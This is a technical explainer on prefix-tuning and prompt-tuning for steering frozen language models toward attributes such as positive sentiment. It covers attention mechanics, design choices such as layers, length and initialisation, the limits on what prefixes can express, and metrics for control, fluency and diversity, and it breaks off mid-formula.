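# Prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning for controlling language models: control, diversity, generalisation and training cost

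## How trained prefixes and soft prompts steer a frozen language model

Prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning make a pretrained language model produce a particular kind of text without changing its weights. In both methods, a developer trains a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) and places them in front of the model's input. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, proposed the first method as an efficient way to turn data tables into sentences and news articles into summaries. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified it into prompt-tuning and tested it on English comprehension tasks. Other researchers soon used both methods to produce text with a chosen attribute, such as positive sentiment, a sports topic or the absence of toxic language.

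### Tokens, attention and the left-hand side

Take an opening that Zhang and Song (2022), in *DisCup*, used when they tested sentiment control: "Doctors there treat underserved Medicaid patients,". A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it replaces each token with an embedding, the vector that a large table holds for that token. In the medium-sized version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model from 2019 on which most early work on steering relied, an embedding has 1,024 entries. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and from the result at the last position the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities,

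$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, the architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat as the standard one. In a transformer, information moves between positions through attention. At each position a layer multiplies the current vector by three fixed matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at a position is a weighted average of values,

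$$o=\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j},\qquad a_j=\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

with $d$ the number of entries in a key. The comparison with a dictionary, which *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) also draws, helps: the query is the word someone looks up, the keys are the headwords and the values are the entries. The difference is that attention returns a blend of all the entries, and an entry counts for more the better its key matches the query. The layer adds this output to the vector already at the position, so the old content survives next to the new. A real layer runs several of these lookups, or attention heads, side by side.

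In a model that generates from left to right, the sum over $j$ covers only the current token and the tokens before it, a variant that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) lists as masked self-attention. Every later position can therefore attend to whatever is at the start of the input, in every layer, throughout generation. Li and Liang give the example that putting "Barack" in front sharply raises the probability that the next word is "Obama".

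A prefix can also steer the model indirectly. Each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early effect can grow. If a prefix makes "and they love" a little more likely after the doctors' sentence than "and they resent", the words "they love" will then influence the rest of the sentence without further help from the prefix. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations over a short span starting at the last input token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control they got by intervening at every generated token, and sometimes a single token was enough. Their method changes the activations of existing tokens instead of adding new tokens, so it differs from prefix-tuning, but the result supports the claim that influence at the start of generation lasts.

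### From a written prompt to a soft prompt to a prefix

The simplest prefix is ordinary text placed before the input. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) surveys the many ways of writing such prompts, most of them templates with a slot for the input. *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses a text prompt as a baseline for controlling sentiment, placing "This is a positive review:" before each test opening. This phrase specifies a genre as well as a sentiment.

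In preliminary trials in 2021, Li and Liang found that an instruction such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" failed with GPT-2 and BART and worked only with the far larger GPT-3. Searching for better wording by computer is also awkward because words are discrete, so a prompt can't be improved in small, measurable steps. The first problem matters less now because current models follow written instructions well. Zhu and Zhu describe prompting as still competitive with activation steering, and sometimes better, when text quality is also counted.

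A soft prompt consists of vectors that need not correspond to words. The developer puts, say, ten vectors of the same size as embeddings in front of the embeddings of the real text, and the model processes the combined sequence as usual. These vectors can be any points in the embedding space, whereas a written prompt can use only the vectors in the embedding table. Liu and colleagues observe more generally that the pieces of a template need not be natural-language words.

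Lester and colleagues examined trained soft prompts by finding the words in the frozen vocabulary nearest to each vector. A vector's five nearest neighbours were usually closely related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while those of random vectors were not. Read in order, though, the neighbours made little sense as an instruction. For soft prompts trained on a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, words such as "science", "technology" and "engineering" often appeared among the neighbours. Lester and colleagues tentatively suggest that a soft prompt may partly prime the model for a subject area. This would be a drawback for someone who wants the prompt to pick up only the sentiment of its training texts.

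A prefix goes further than a soft prompt because it acts directly at every layer. In a left-to-right model, a soft prompt enters only at the input, and the frozen layers compute its keys and values. With a prefix, the developer trains the keys and values themselves, separately for each layer. The formulas in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) show that prefix positions need no queries, because they only supply keys and values for later tokens to attend to. Qian and colleagues train one prefix per attribute. In their example, GPT-2 with the positive prefix completes "The book" with "is good".

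Li and Liang rank written prompts, soft prompts and prefixes in increasing order of expressive power. A soft prompt can reproduce any written prompt by using the same embeddings. A prefix can reproduce any soft prompt placed at the start of a left-to-right model's input, because the soft prompt cannot attend to later text and so always produces the same keys and values, which a prefix can set directly. The argument about prefixes does not hold for the T5 models that Lester and colleagues used. T5's encoder attends in both directions, so the soft prompt's internal representation adapts to each input, which they count as an advantage of their design. Greater expressive power also does not guarantee that training will find good settings.

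The attention formula also shows what a prefix does to the text behind it. Split the sum into the part over prefix positions and the part over real tokens, and the output becomes

$$o=(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,o_{\text{prefix}},$$

where $o_{\text{text}}$ is the output without the prefix, $o_{\text{prefix}}$ is a weighted average of the trained values, and $\lambda$ is the prefix's share of the total weight. If the real tokens have weights that sum to 4 and the prefix adds 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.2. The share depends on the query, so it can be large where an evaluative word might come next and close to nothing in the middle of a name. But within a head the prefix gains influence only by taking it from the text.

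*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on activation steering, cites earlier analyses of the same reweighting and argues that prefix-tuning may harm the model's general usefulness by suppressing its original signals. Partly for that reason, it leaves prefix-tuning out of its experiments. The objection is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) has "prefix-tuned" in its full title, but the vectors it trains enter only at the embedding layer, which makes them a soft prompt in the sense above. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses "soft prompting" for methods that usually train parameters in every layer, and contrasts them with its own method, which trains a single embedding per behaviour. When two papers seem to disagree about "prefixes", it helps to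 check first which layers the vectors enter.

### The control task

Zhang and Song define the task as follows. Given an opening $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and an attribute $C$, the system should generate a continuation $x_{t+1},\dots,x_n$ from

$$p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,C)$$

so that the whole text has the attribute, and they want it to be fluent and varied as well. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) states the goal slightly differently: the continuation should fit both the opening and the attribute. The difference matters little when the opening is neutral. After an angry opening, a mildly pleased continuation might satisfy the 2023 wording and still leave a text that is negative overall.

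In the running example, the attribute is positive sentiment. A continuation such as "and the clinic has cut waiting times to a week" would succeed because it is positive and fits the opening. "But funding runs out in March" fits the opening but is not positive. "What a wonderful, wonderful day!" also fails because it is unrelated to the opening, though a classifier that checks only for sentiment would pass it.

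### Plain training

To get a positive prefix or soft prompt, the developer collects texts with positive sentiment, often film reviews because these come with ratings, and trains the vectors to make those texts more probable. Write $D$ for the collection, $\phi$ for the frozen weights of the model and $P$ for the trained vectors. Plain training solves

$$\max_{P}\;\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log p_{\phi}(x_t\mid x_{<t},\,P).$$

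The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product above, so the formula selects the vectors that make the frozen model most likely to produce the collection. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises the same quantity over $\phi$. Li and Liang train for tasks with a separate input, such as summarisation, so they sum only over the tokens of the desired output. Attribute control has no separate input, so Qian and colleagues sum over the whole text.

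Gradient descent finds the vectors in small steps. Suppose a training review contains "a warm and funny film", and that after "a warm and" the model gives "funny" a probability of 0.02. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 3.9. For each number in $P$, the training program calculates the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, then moves the number slightly that way. If the probability rises to 0.05, the loss falls to about 3.0. The program repeats this over thousands of examples. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, stress that training propagates the error back through the entire model but updates only the new vectors. Whoever trains the vectors therefore needs the model's weights, or a provider willing to run the training, even though no weight changes.

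The attribute does not appear in the formula, which matters for control. Sentiment enters only through the choice of texts in $D$, and the formula rewards the vectors equally for anything else those texts have in common, such as length, tone or a habit of mentioning directors. It also contains no negative examples to show what the output should avoid. The newer *How You Begin is How You Reason* keeps the soft prompt and the frozen model but trains by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

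### Rival methods, and the appeal of a shared model

Trained vectors are one of several ways to steer a language model. Lorandi and Belz (2026) cover most of the others in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, and find that sentiment, topic and required keywords are the most common targets of control.

Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights on texts that have the desired attribute. Adapters such as LoRA leave the original weights unchanged and add small trainable weights inside the model. Lester and colleagues note that adapters change the function that processes the input, while a soft prompt changes only the input. Decoding-time guidance uses a second model to raise or lower token probabilities at each step of generation. A written prompt asks for the attribute in words. Activation steering adds a fixed vector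 to the model's internal activations, and is more similar to prompting than it appears. Zhu and Zhu prove that, in a single attention head with the rest of the context fixed, a suitable shift of one existing token can exactly reproduce the output that one extra prompt token would give. Their proof requires a direction in which the key changes but the value does not, and they do not claim the equivalence for a whole model.

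Prefixes attracted interest in 2021 mostly because they save storage. A company that fine-tunes a model separately for twenty attributes has to store twenty models. With prefixes, it stores one model and twenty small files. In Li and Liang's table-to-text experiments, each prefix had roughly 250,000 parameters, compared with 345 million in GPT-2 medium. Li and Liang also suggest that each user could have a prefix trained only on that person's data, so the operator could add or delete users without changing the model or mixing their data.

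Prefixes also make it easier to serve many tasks at once. Graphics processors are efficient when they handle many requests in one batch, which requires all the requests to go through the same computation. A request for cheerful text and a request for sports news can't share a batch if each has to go to a separately fine-tuned model. With prefixes, the server puts the right vectors in front of each request and runs them all through one frozen model. Lester and Constant make the same case for soft prompts, which are smaller still. Li and Liang added that adapters could not share a batch across users in this way. That was fair in 2021, but serving software can now batch requests with different LoRA adapters, so prefixes have less of an advantage over adapters, though they keep their advantage over separately fine-tuned models.

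These savings would matter little if the text got worse. Vectors trained to make one collection of texts more probable may also make the model's output less varied, so that its positive continuations read much alike. They may also work less well on openings that don't resemble the training texts. For example, vectors trained on film reviews may do worse on a news story about Medicaid, or bring the subject matter of film reviews into it. The main remedy is to train with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute, but every score it computes adds computation and so reduces the savings.

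## Choosing where the vectors go, how many there are and how they start

Before training starts, a developer who wants GPT-2 medium to continue the doctors' sentence cheerfully must choose which layers get vectors, how many positions to add, what values the vectors start with, and whether to train them directly. Most experiments on these choices used other tasks, such as describing a restaurant from a table of facts or answering comprehension questions. Their results give sensible first settings for controlling sentiment or topic, but the developer will probably need to adjust them.

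### At the embedding layer or at every layer

In each layer, a prefix position consists of one key and one value. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and its keys and values have 1,024 entries each, so ten positions need

$$10\times 24\times 2\times 1024 = 491{,}520$$

numbers, about 0.14% of the model's 345 million weights. Training has to supply every one of these numbers, whereas ten soft-prompt vectors need only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, because the frozen layers work out the rest. At four bytes per number, the prefix takes up about 2 megabytes, the soft prompt 41 kilobytes and the model 1.4 gigabytes. Both are so small next to the model that storage rarely decides the matter.

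Li and Liang measured how much vectors in the deeper layers contribute to output quality on E2E, a dataset of about 50,000 examples, each pairing a table of facts about a restaurant with a description of it. They scored GPT-2 medium's descriptions with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences the output shares with reference descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the developer trains | Numbers to store | BLEU on E2E |
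|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 1 vector | 1,024 | 48.1 |
| Soft prompt, 10 vectors | 10,240 | 62.2 |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20,480 | 61.9 |
| Prefix, 5 positions in every layer | 245,760 | 69.7 |
| All the model's weights | 345 million | 68.2 |

The prefix beat the best soft prompt by 7.5 BLEU points and slightly beat full fine-tuning. However, the prefix both reaches more layers and has many more trained values than the soft prompt, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Doubling the soft prompt from 10 to 20 vectors did not raise BLEU, which suggests that the number of trained values doesn't fully explain the gap. A soft prompt with as many trained values as the prefix would need 240 vectors, and Li and Liang did not train one that long.

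In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) put the same number of vectors into either the lowest or the highest layers of BERT-large, a 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. The highest layers always gave better results, and on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, vectors in layers 17 to 24 alone came very close to vectors in all 24. They attribute this to vectors near the output influencing the prediction more directly. These experiments only covered text classification, so whether vectors in the upper third of GPT-2's layers would be enough to control sentiment is an open question.

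Li and Liang also tried placing the vectors between the table and the description instead of in front of both. BLEU fell to 67.9 with one position and 66.7 with twenty. They attribute the drop to the fact that vectors placed after the table can't change how the model processes it and can affect only the description. For attribute control, this favours putting the vectors in front of the opening, although the drop was small.

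### Soft prompts catch up in large models

Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for five sizes of frozen T5 model, the largest with 11 billion weights, and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. The soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning on the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, the soft prompt matched even a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters.

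Liu, Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. On a set of yes/no questions, RoBERTa-large, with 355 million weights, scored 86.9 after fine-tuning, 84.8 with vectors in every layer and 62.3 with vectors only at the embedding layer. In a model with 10 billion weights, all three methods scored between 88.7 and 88.8. The gap for RoBERTa-large was far larger on harder tasks. When it had to pick out the answer to a question from a passage, it scored 94.6 after fine-tuning, 94.4 with vectors in every layer and 12.0 with vectors only at the embedding layer.

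GPT-2 medium is about the size of RoBERTa-large, so a prefix is the safer choice for the cheerful continuation. In a model of ten billion weights or more, a soft prompt may do as well and is simpler to train. The evidence for using a soft prompt in a large model comes from tasks whose answer is a label or a short phrase, and neither group tested whether it controls open-ended text as well as a prefix does.

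The frozen model's earlier training matters too. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text, and every output it produced in that training began with a special marker. Lester and colleagues suspected that this tendency would be hard to override with a soft prompt. This proved true of the mid-sized models, which on many tasks never learned to produce a valid answer and scored 0%, either copying pieces of the input or returning nothing. Three runs gave similar results, so the failures were not due to chance. Lester and colleagues fixed the problem by training T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of its original training, before freezing it. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary text from the start, so it avoids this problem.

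### How many positions

In Li and Liang's experiments, results improved as the prefix grew to about 10 positions for table descriptions and about 200 for news summaries. Longer prefixes reached a lower loss on the training texts but did slightly worse on the test texts, a usual sign that the extra vectors were overfitting to peculiarities of the training examples. The added length barely slowed generation, because a graphics processor handles all the prefix positions in parallel.

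Other researchers also found that adding vectors soon stops helping, though at different points. Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most of their models needed more than one vector to do well but gained little beyond 20, and the larger ones did slightly worse beyond 100. The 11-billion-parameter model did well with one. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that train few parameters, reports that T5-Large stops improving at 20 vectors and the larger T5-XL at 5. Liu, Ji and colleagues found that simple classification worked best with fewer than 20 prompt positions, while labelling every word in a sentence needed around 100.

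More recent work on larger models found little benefit from longer prefixes on most benchmarks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, compared prefixes of 32 positions with prefixes as long as the worked examples for each task. With Llama 3-8B, the longer prefix scored 52.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, against 52.7% for the shorter one. It lowered accuracy by about a point on two other benchmarks, but raised it from 9.3% to 20.5% on a set of visual puzzles.

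Steering the model towards positive sentiment seems closer to simple classification than to summarising a news story, because the prefix has to convey one property rather than pick out details of a long input. Ten to twenty positions is therefore a reasonable guess, which the developer can test by measuring the loss on held-out texts.

### What the vectors hold at the start

Training changes the vectors in small steps, so their starting values influence where they end up. The simplest option is to start with random numbers. Li and Liang instead fed real words through the frozen model and copied the keys and values it computed in every layer. With only about 100 training examples, the random start gave poor results that varied a lot between runs, and the real-word start was clearly better. Task-related words such as "summarization" worked slightly better than unrelated words such as "elephant",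 but both beat random numbers. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from starting with the kind of keys and values the frozen layers already handle, rather than from the meaning of the words.

A soft prompt can start from word embeddings in the same way. Lester and colleagues tried starting from random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the answer words the model should output. The answer words worked best. The starting point made a large difference in the smaller models but none in the model with 11 billion weights. They also found that a vector that began as an answer word usually still had that word among its nearest neighbours after training.

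Starting words can persist in the trained vectors, which matters for attribute control. If a developer starts the vectors from "positive film review", traces of "film" may remain and the output might drift towards cinema. Starting from words that name only the attribute, such as "cheerful, hopeful, positive", seems safer. This is an inference from soft prompts for comprehension tasks, and Lester and colleagues did not test it on generated text.

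The starting point still matters for prefixes in larger and newer models. Lu and colleagues found that their plain prefixes did best when they started from the embeddings of real tokens. With that start, their 32-position prefix raised Llama 3-8B's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 52.7%, from 40.9% for the untouched model without any examples.

Lu and colleagues improved on this by running the frozen model over a few worked examples of the task, copying the resulting keys and values, and training from there. Accuracy rose to 57.9%, and results varied less across different sets of examples. While training on one example, they hid the part of the prefix that came from it, since otherwise the model could look up the answer there. They also randomly dropped positions during training. With neither measure, accuracy was 51.4%, hardly better than the 50.4% from putting the examples in the prompt with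 no training. Plain prefix-tuning did worse than these untrained examples on five recent models.

For sentiment, the equivalent would be to start from the keys and values of several positive texts. That would probably be a strong starting point, but the keys and values would also encode what the texts are about, so a developer should choose texts on widely different subjects.

### A network that exists only during training

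Li and Liang found that training the prefix numbers directly was unstable and gave slightly lower final quality. The results depended heavily on the starting values and the learning rate (the size of each training step). They instead gave each position a shorter vector, of 512 numbers in the table experiments, and used a neural network to turn it into all the keys and values for that position. For GPT-2 medium, the network's output is 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per position. Gradient descent adjusts both the short vectors and the network's weights. When training ends, the developer runs the network once, saves its output as the prefix and discards the network.

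The network is far larger than the prefix it produces. A single matrix that maps 512 numbers to 49,152 has about 25 million weights, roughly fifty times as many numbers as a ten-position prefix contains. The network takes up memory during training but not afterwards, when only the prefix is used.

The network adds many parameters but makes training steadier, partly because the keys and values no longer move independently. When the developer trains them directly, a step may make a key match the right queries before its value is any good, and the position then adds poor content to the text. With the network, both come from the same short vector and so change together. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of this argument precise. It treats each position as an expert whose key determines its weight and whose value is its contribution, and proves that when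 key and value share an underlying vector, fewer examples are needed to estimate both to a given accuracy. The proof covers a simplified regression problem with one attention head and one output position, but the paper's experiments on images and text also favour the shared structure.

Their account also helps explain why Lester and colleagues could train soft prompts without a network. The frozen model computes a soft prompt's keys and values from the same vector, so they already share trainable parameters.

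Liu, Ji and colleagues found that the network consistently helped on some comprehension datasets but made no difference or did harm on others. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still lists dependence on prefix length and starting point as limitations of prefix-tuning. When training a prefix, a developer should use the network by default and drop it if training the vectors directly works as well on held-out texts.

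### What trained vectors cannot do

A developer can get all these choices right and still fail, because some behaviours may be out of reach of any prefix. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, start from the share $\lambda$ of attention that a prefix takes from the text. Every real token's weight shrinks by the same factor:

$$a'_j=(1-\lambda)\,a_j .$$

Suppose that, at the end of the doctors' sentence, an attention head gives "treat" a weight of 0.6 and "patients" a weight of 0.3. A prefix that takes a fifth of the total attention leaves them with 0.48 and 0.24. "Treat" still gets twice the weight of "patients", and no choice of prefix vectors can change this ratio within that layer. Full fine-tuning can change it, because it updates the matrices that produce queries and keys.

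The prefix can also add only a limited range of vectors to a head's output. With one position, it adds a fixed vector, and the text affects only the vector's scale. With ten positions, it can add many different blends of ten fixed vectors. Petrov and colleagues found that the model spread its attention across the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the blend hardly changed. This may be one reason why long prefixes help so little.

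In one test, a very small transformer learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix got 0%. The model's only attention head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it attend to the largest first.

Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task applied, so the model picked one at random. A prefix for any one task raised accuracy on that task from about 25% to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the model computes all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix's fixed addition pushes the later layers towards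 one of them.

Prefixes could also combine skills to some extent. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a ten-position prefix reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which the model had never seen as a single task. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, though this task is easy enough for a two-layer transformer. In a separate test, a LoRA adapter learned the counting task to 92%, while a twelve-position prefix with the same number of parameters got 0%. The failure therefore came from where the trained parameters were placed, not from how few there were.

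Having more than one layer eases the restriction but doesn't remove it. A prefix in one layer changes that layer's output, which changes the queries and keys in the next layer, so attention there can shift. Petrov and colleagues analysed two layers and found that each new term in the second layer's attention scores depended on a single token. Fine-tuning can also change how pairs of tokens interact.

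Trained vectors can be far more powerful than this in a model designed to use them. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer that a single soft-prompt vector controls completely. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model must answer each possible input token with one output token. There are 27 ways to assign outputs to inputs, and a written prompt of one token can select at most three of them. A soft-prompt vector with three entries can select any of the 27, because each entry can encode the answer for one input and the model only has to read off the right entry. Petrov and colleagues had to choose the model's weights by hand to make it use the vector as a lookup table, and ordinary language models do not process their inputs like this.

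This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement in the theory. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that prefixes can make even a very small pretrained transformer a universal approximator of sequence-to-sequence functions. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends universal approximation to models with random, untrained weights, with a trade-off between the length of the soft prompt and the width of the model. These results show what is possible with suitable frozen weights, but a developer has one particular model, and soft prompts can't make every model do everything. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives two training examples, with a token in common, that no soft prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer reproduce. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context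 Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested soft prompts on a model that had learned to predict the tosses of coins with every possible bias. In a new setting with only two kinds of coin, soft prompts improved the model's predictions but could not make them optimal.

Attribute control is mostly a favourable case for prefix-tuning. GPT-2 was trained on a lot of cheerful text and can already write it, so the prefix only has to select that behaviour, much as it selected one of the four digit tasks. If the frozen model sometimes produces a positive continuation when sampled a hundred times from the same opening, it already has the behaviour that the prefix needs to select. An attribute that the model never produces, such as an invented notation or a dialect absent from its training data, is a much worse candidate.

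The limitation is also useful, because a prefix leaves the model's other abilities intact. But this includes unwanted abilities, so a prefix that suppresses toxic language does not remove the model's capacity to produce it.

Most of this evidence comes from toy models. Petrov and colleagues also checked LLaMA, a full-scale language model, and found that a prefix in the first layer left the relative attention among the text's tokens unchanged and added a vector with a constant direction. They leave open how far the failures on whole tasks carry over to large models, which acquire much more complex behaviour in pretraining. The result about attention weights within a single layer holds exactly for models of any size. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes one response, moving the prefix out of the attention formula into a separate trained module.

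### A first setting and the signs of trouble

To get cheerful continuations from GPT-2 medium, a developer could begin with ten positions in every layer, starting from the keys and values that the frozen model computes for about ten tokens of plainly positive wording. The small network would produce the vectors during training, and it could first be trained to reproduce those starting values. Li and Liang's default settings are a reasonable next step: a learning rate of 0.00005, batches of five texts and ten passes through the data. Two or three runs with different random seeds show whether the result is stable. With a model of ten billion weights or more, a soft prompt of five to twenty vectors, started from words for the attribute, is worth trying first.

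| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss jumps about, or runs with different seeds end far apart | Random starting values, or direct training of a prefix | Start from real words, add the network, lower the learning rate |
| The loss keeps falling on training texts and rises on held-out texts | Too many positions or too much training | Shorten the prefix or stop earlier |
| A soft prompt's training loss levels off high in a small model | Vectors at the embedding layer have too little influence | Train a prefix in every layer |
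| The output is empty or copies the opening | Habits from the frozen model's earlier training | Use a model trained to continue ordinary text |
| A well-started prefix barely lowers the loss, but an adapter of the same size does | The model lacks an attention pattern that the attribute needs | Use the adapter |

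## Measuring control, fluency and diversity

A developer who wants cheerful continuations of the doctors' sentence should choose the tests before training anything, so that the results can't influence the choice. A handful of outputs is too few to judge a method by, so researchers generate hundreds or thousands of texts and score them for control, fluency and diversity. These scores are used in place of a human reader's opinion, and each has faults that can favour one steering method over another.

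### Control effectiveness

Control effectiveness is the share of outputs that get the intended label from a classifier. For $N$ texts, an intended attribute $C$ and a classifier $c$,

$$\text{CE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,c(x_i)=C\,],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the label matches and 0 if it doesn't. If the developer asks for 200 positive continuations and the classifier labels 174 of them positive, control effectiveness is 87%.

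A control score should be compared with a baseline. Researchers usually ask for equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a system that ignores the request still scores about 50%. With four topics, it scores about 25%.

The choice of openings matters just as much. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 100,000 openings from web pages and generated 25 continuations of each with GPT-2 Large. They called an opening neutral if 12 or 13 of the continuations were positive, and negative if all 25 were negative. With DExperts, their decoding-time guidance method, 94.5% of continuations were positive after neutral openings but only 36.4% after negative ones.

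Classifiers also make mistakes, and they may make more on text unlike their training data. Many sentiment classifiers were trained on film reviews, which have little in common with a news story about Medicaid. In the DExperts experiments, both the steering models and the classifier were trained on film reviews. A system and a classifier trained on similar data may make the same errors, which would make the score too high.

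### Perplexity and SLOR

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model $r$, which is usually not the model that wrote it:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_r(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right).$$

If the reference model gives every token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20, as if 20 tokens were equally likely at each step. Researchers usually take lower perplexity to mean more fluent text.

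Perplexity can be a badly misleading measure of fluency. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity for 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles and got an average of 412. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, which ruins the text, the average fell to 4.8. In a separate test, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

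Perplexity is also unstable for short texts. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones scored lower. One ten-token sentence scored 188 alone, but 61 when Wang and colleagues joined it to the sentence before it. Continuations in control experiments are often only 20 tokens long, so they fall in this unstable range.

SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects the log-probability for word frequency as well as length:

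$$\text{SLOR}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\log p_r(x)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_u(x_t)\right).$$

Here $p_u(x_t)$ is the probability of a token without any context, roughly how common it is. A higher score is better. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, explain the correction with two sentences, "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which are equally fluent even though "Tuvalu" is rarer than "France".

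Suppose the reference model gives "France" a probability of 0.01 in this position and "Tuvalu" 0.0001, while without context the probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.0000001. "Tuvalu" contributes more to perplexity because its probability in context is lower. But the context makes each word a thousand times more likely, so each adds the same amount, about 6.9, to the sum inside SLOR's brackets.

Kann and colleagues compared SLOR and perplexity with human fluency ratings of 2,955 texts that four systems had shortened. SLOR had a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings and perplexity 0.33, so SLOR did better but was still far from a substitute for human readers. They computed the probabilities with a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. For early transformers, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a log-probability with only a length penalty predicts human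 judgements better than SLOR.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) tested scores based on string probability on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The best two, SLOR and the average log-probability per token, would rank a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

SLOR also has a problem with repetition. Its formula implies that repeating a phrase raises the score, because the tokens become easier to predict from context while their context-free probabilities stay the same. A fluency score therefore needs to be read alongside a diversity score. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two into one number, the square of distinct-2 divided by the logarithm of perplexity, but this makes it harder to see which of the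 two changed.

### Distinct-n

Distinct-n is the usual measure of diversity:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of all }n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

The text "the cat sat the cat ran" has six words, of which four are different (the, cat, sat, ran), so distinct-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. It has five pairs of adjacent words: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat the", "the cat" again and "cat ran". Four are different, so distinct-2 is 4/5, or 0.80. All four of its three-word sequences are different, so distinct-3 is 1.

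A second output, "the cat sat the dog ran", has five different words out of six, so it scores 0.83 on its own. Pooled, the two outputs have twelve words but only five different ones, so distinct-1 is 5/12, or 0.42, lower than the score of either text. Each extra word adds to the total, but it adds to the number of different words only if it hasn't appeared before. Because a vocabulary is finite, the score keeps falling as the pool grows. A pool of 100,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can't score above 0.5 even if every word in the vocabulary appears.

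Distinct-1 scores from samples of different sizes cannot be compared to tell which texts are more varied. Liu, Sap and colleagues calculated the score separately for each opening, over 25 short continuations, and plain GPT-2 Large scored 0.58. Lorandi and Belz pooled far more text in their re-test, and no sentiment system scored above 0.14.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, propose a correction. They divide the number of different words $N$ by the number one would expect from drawing $C$ words at random from a vocabulary of size $V$:

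$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

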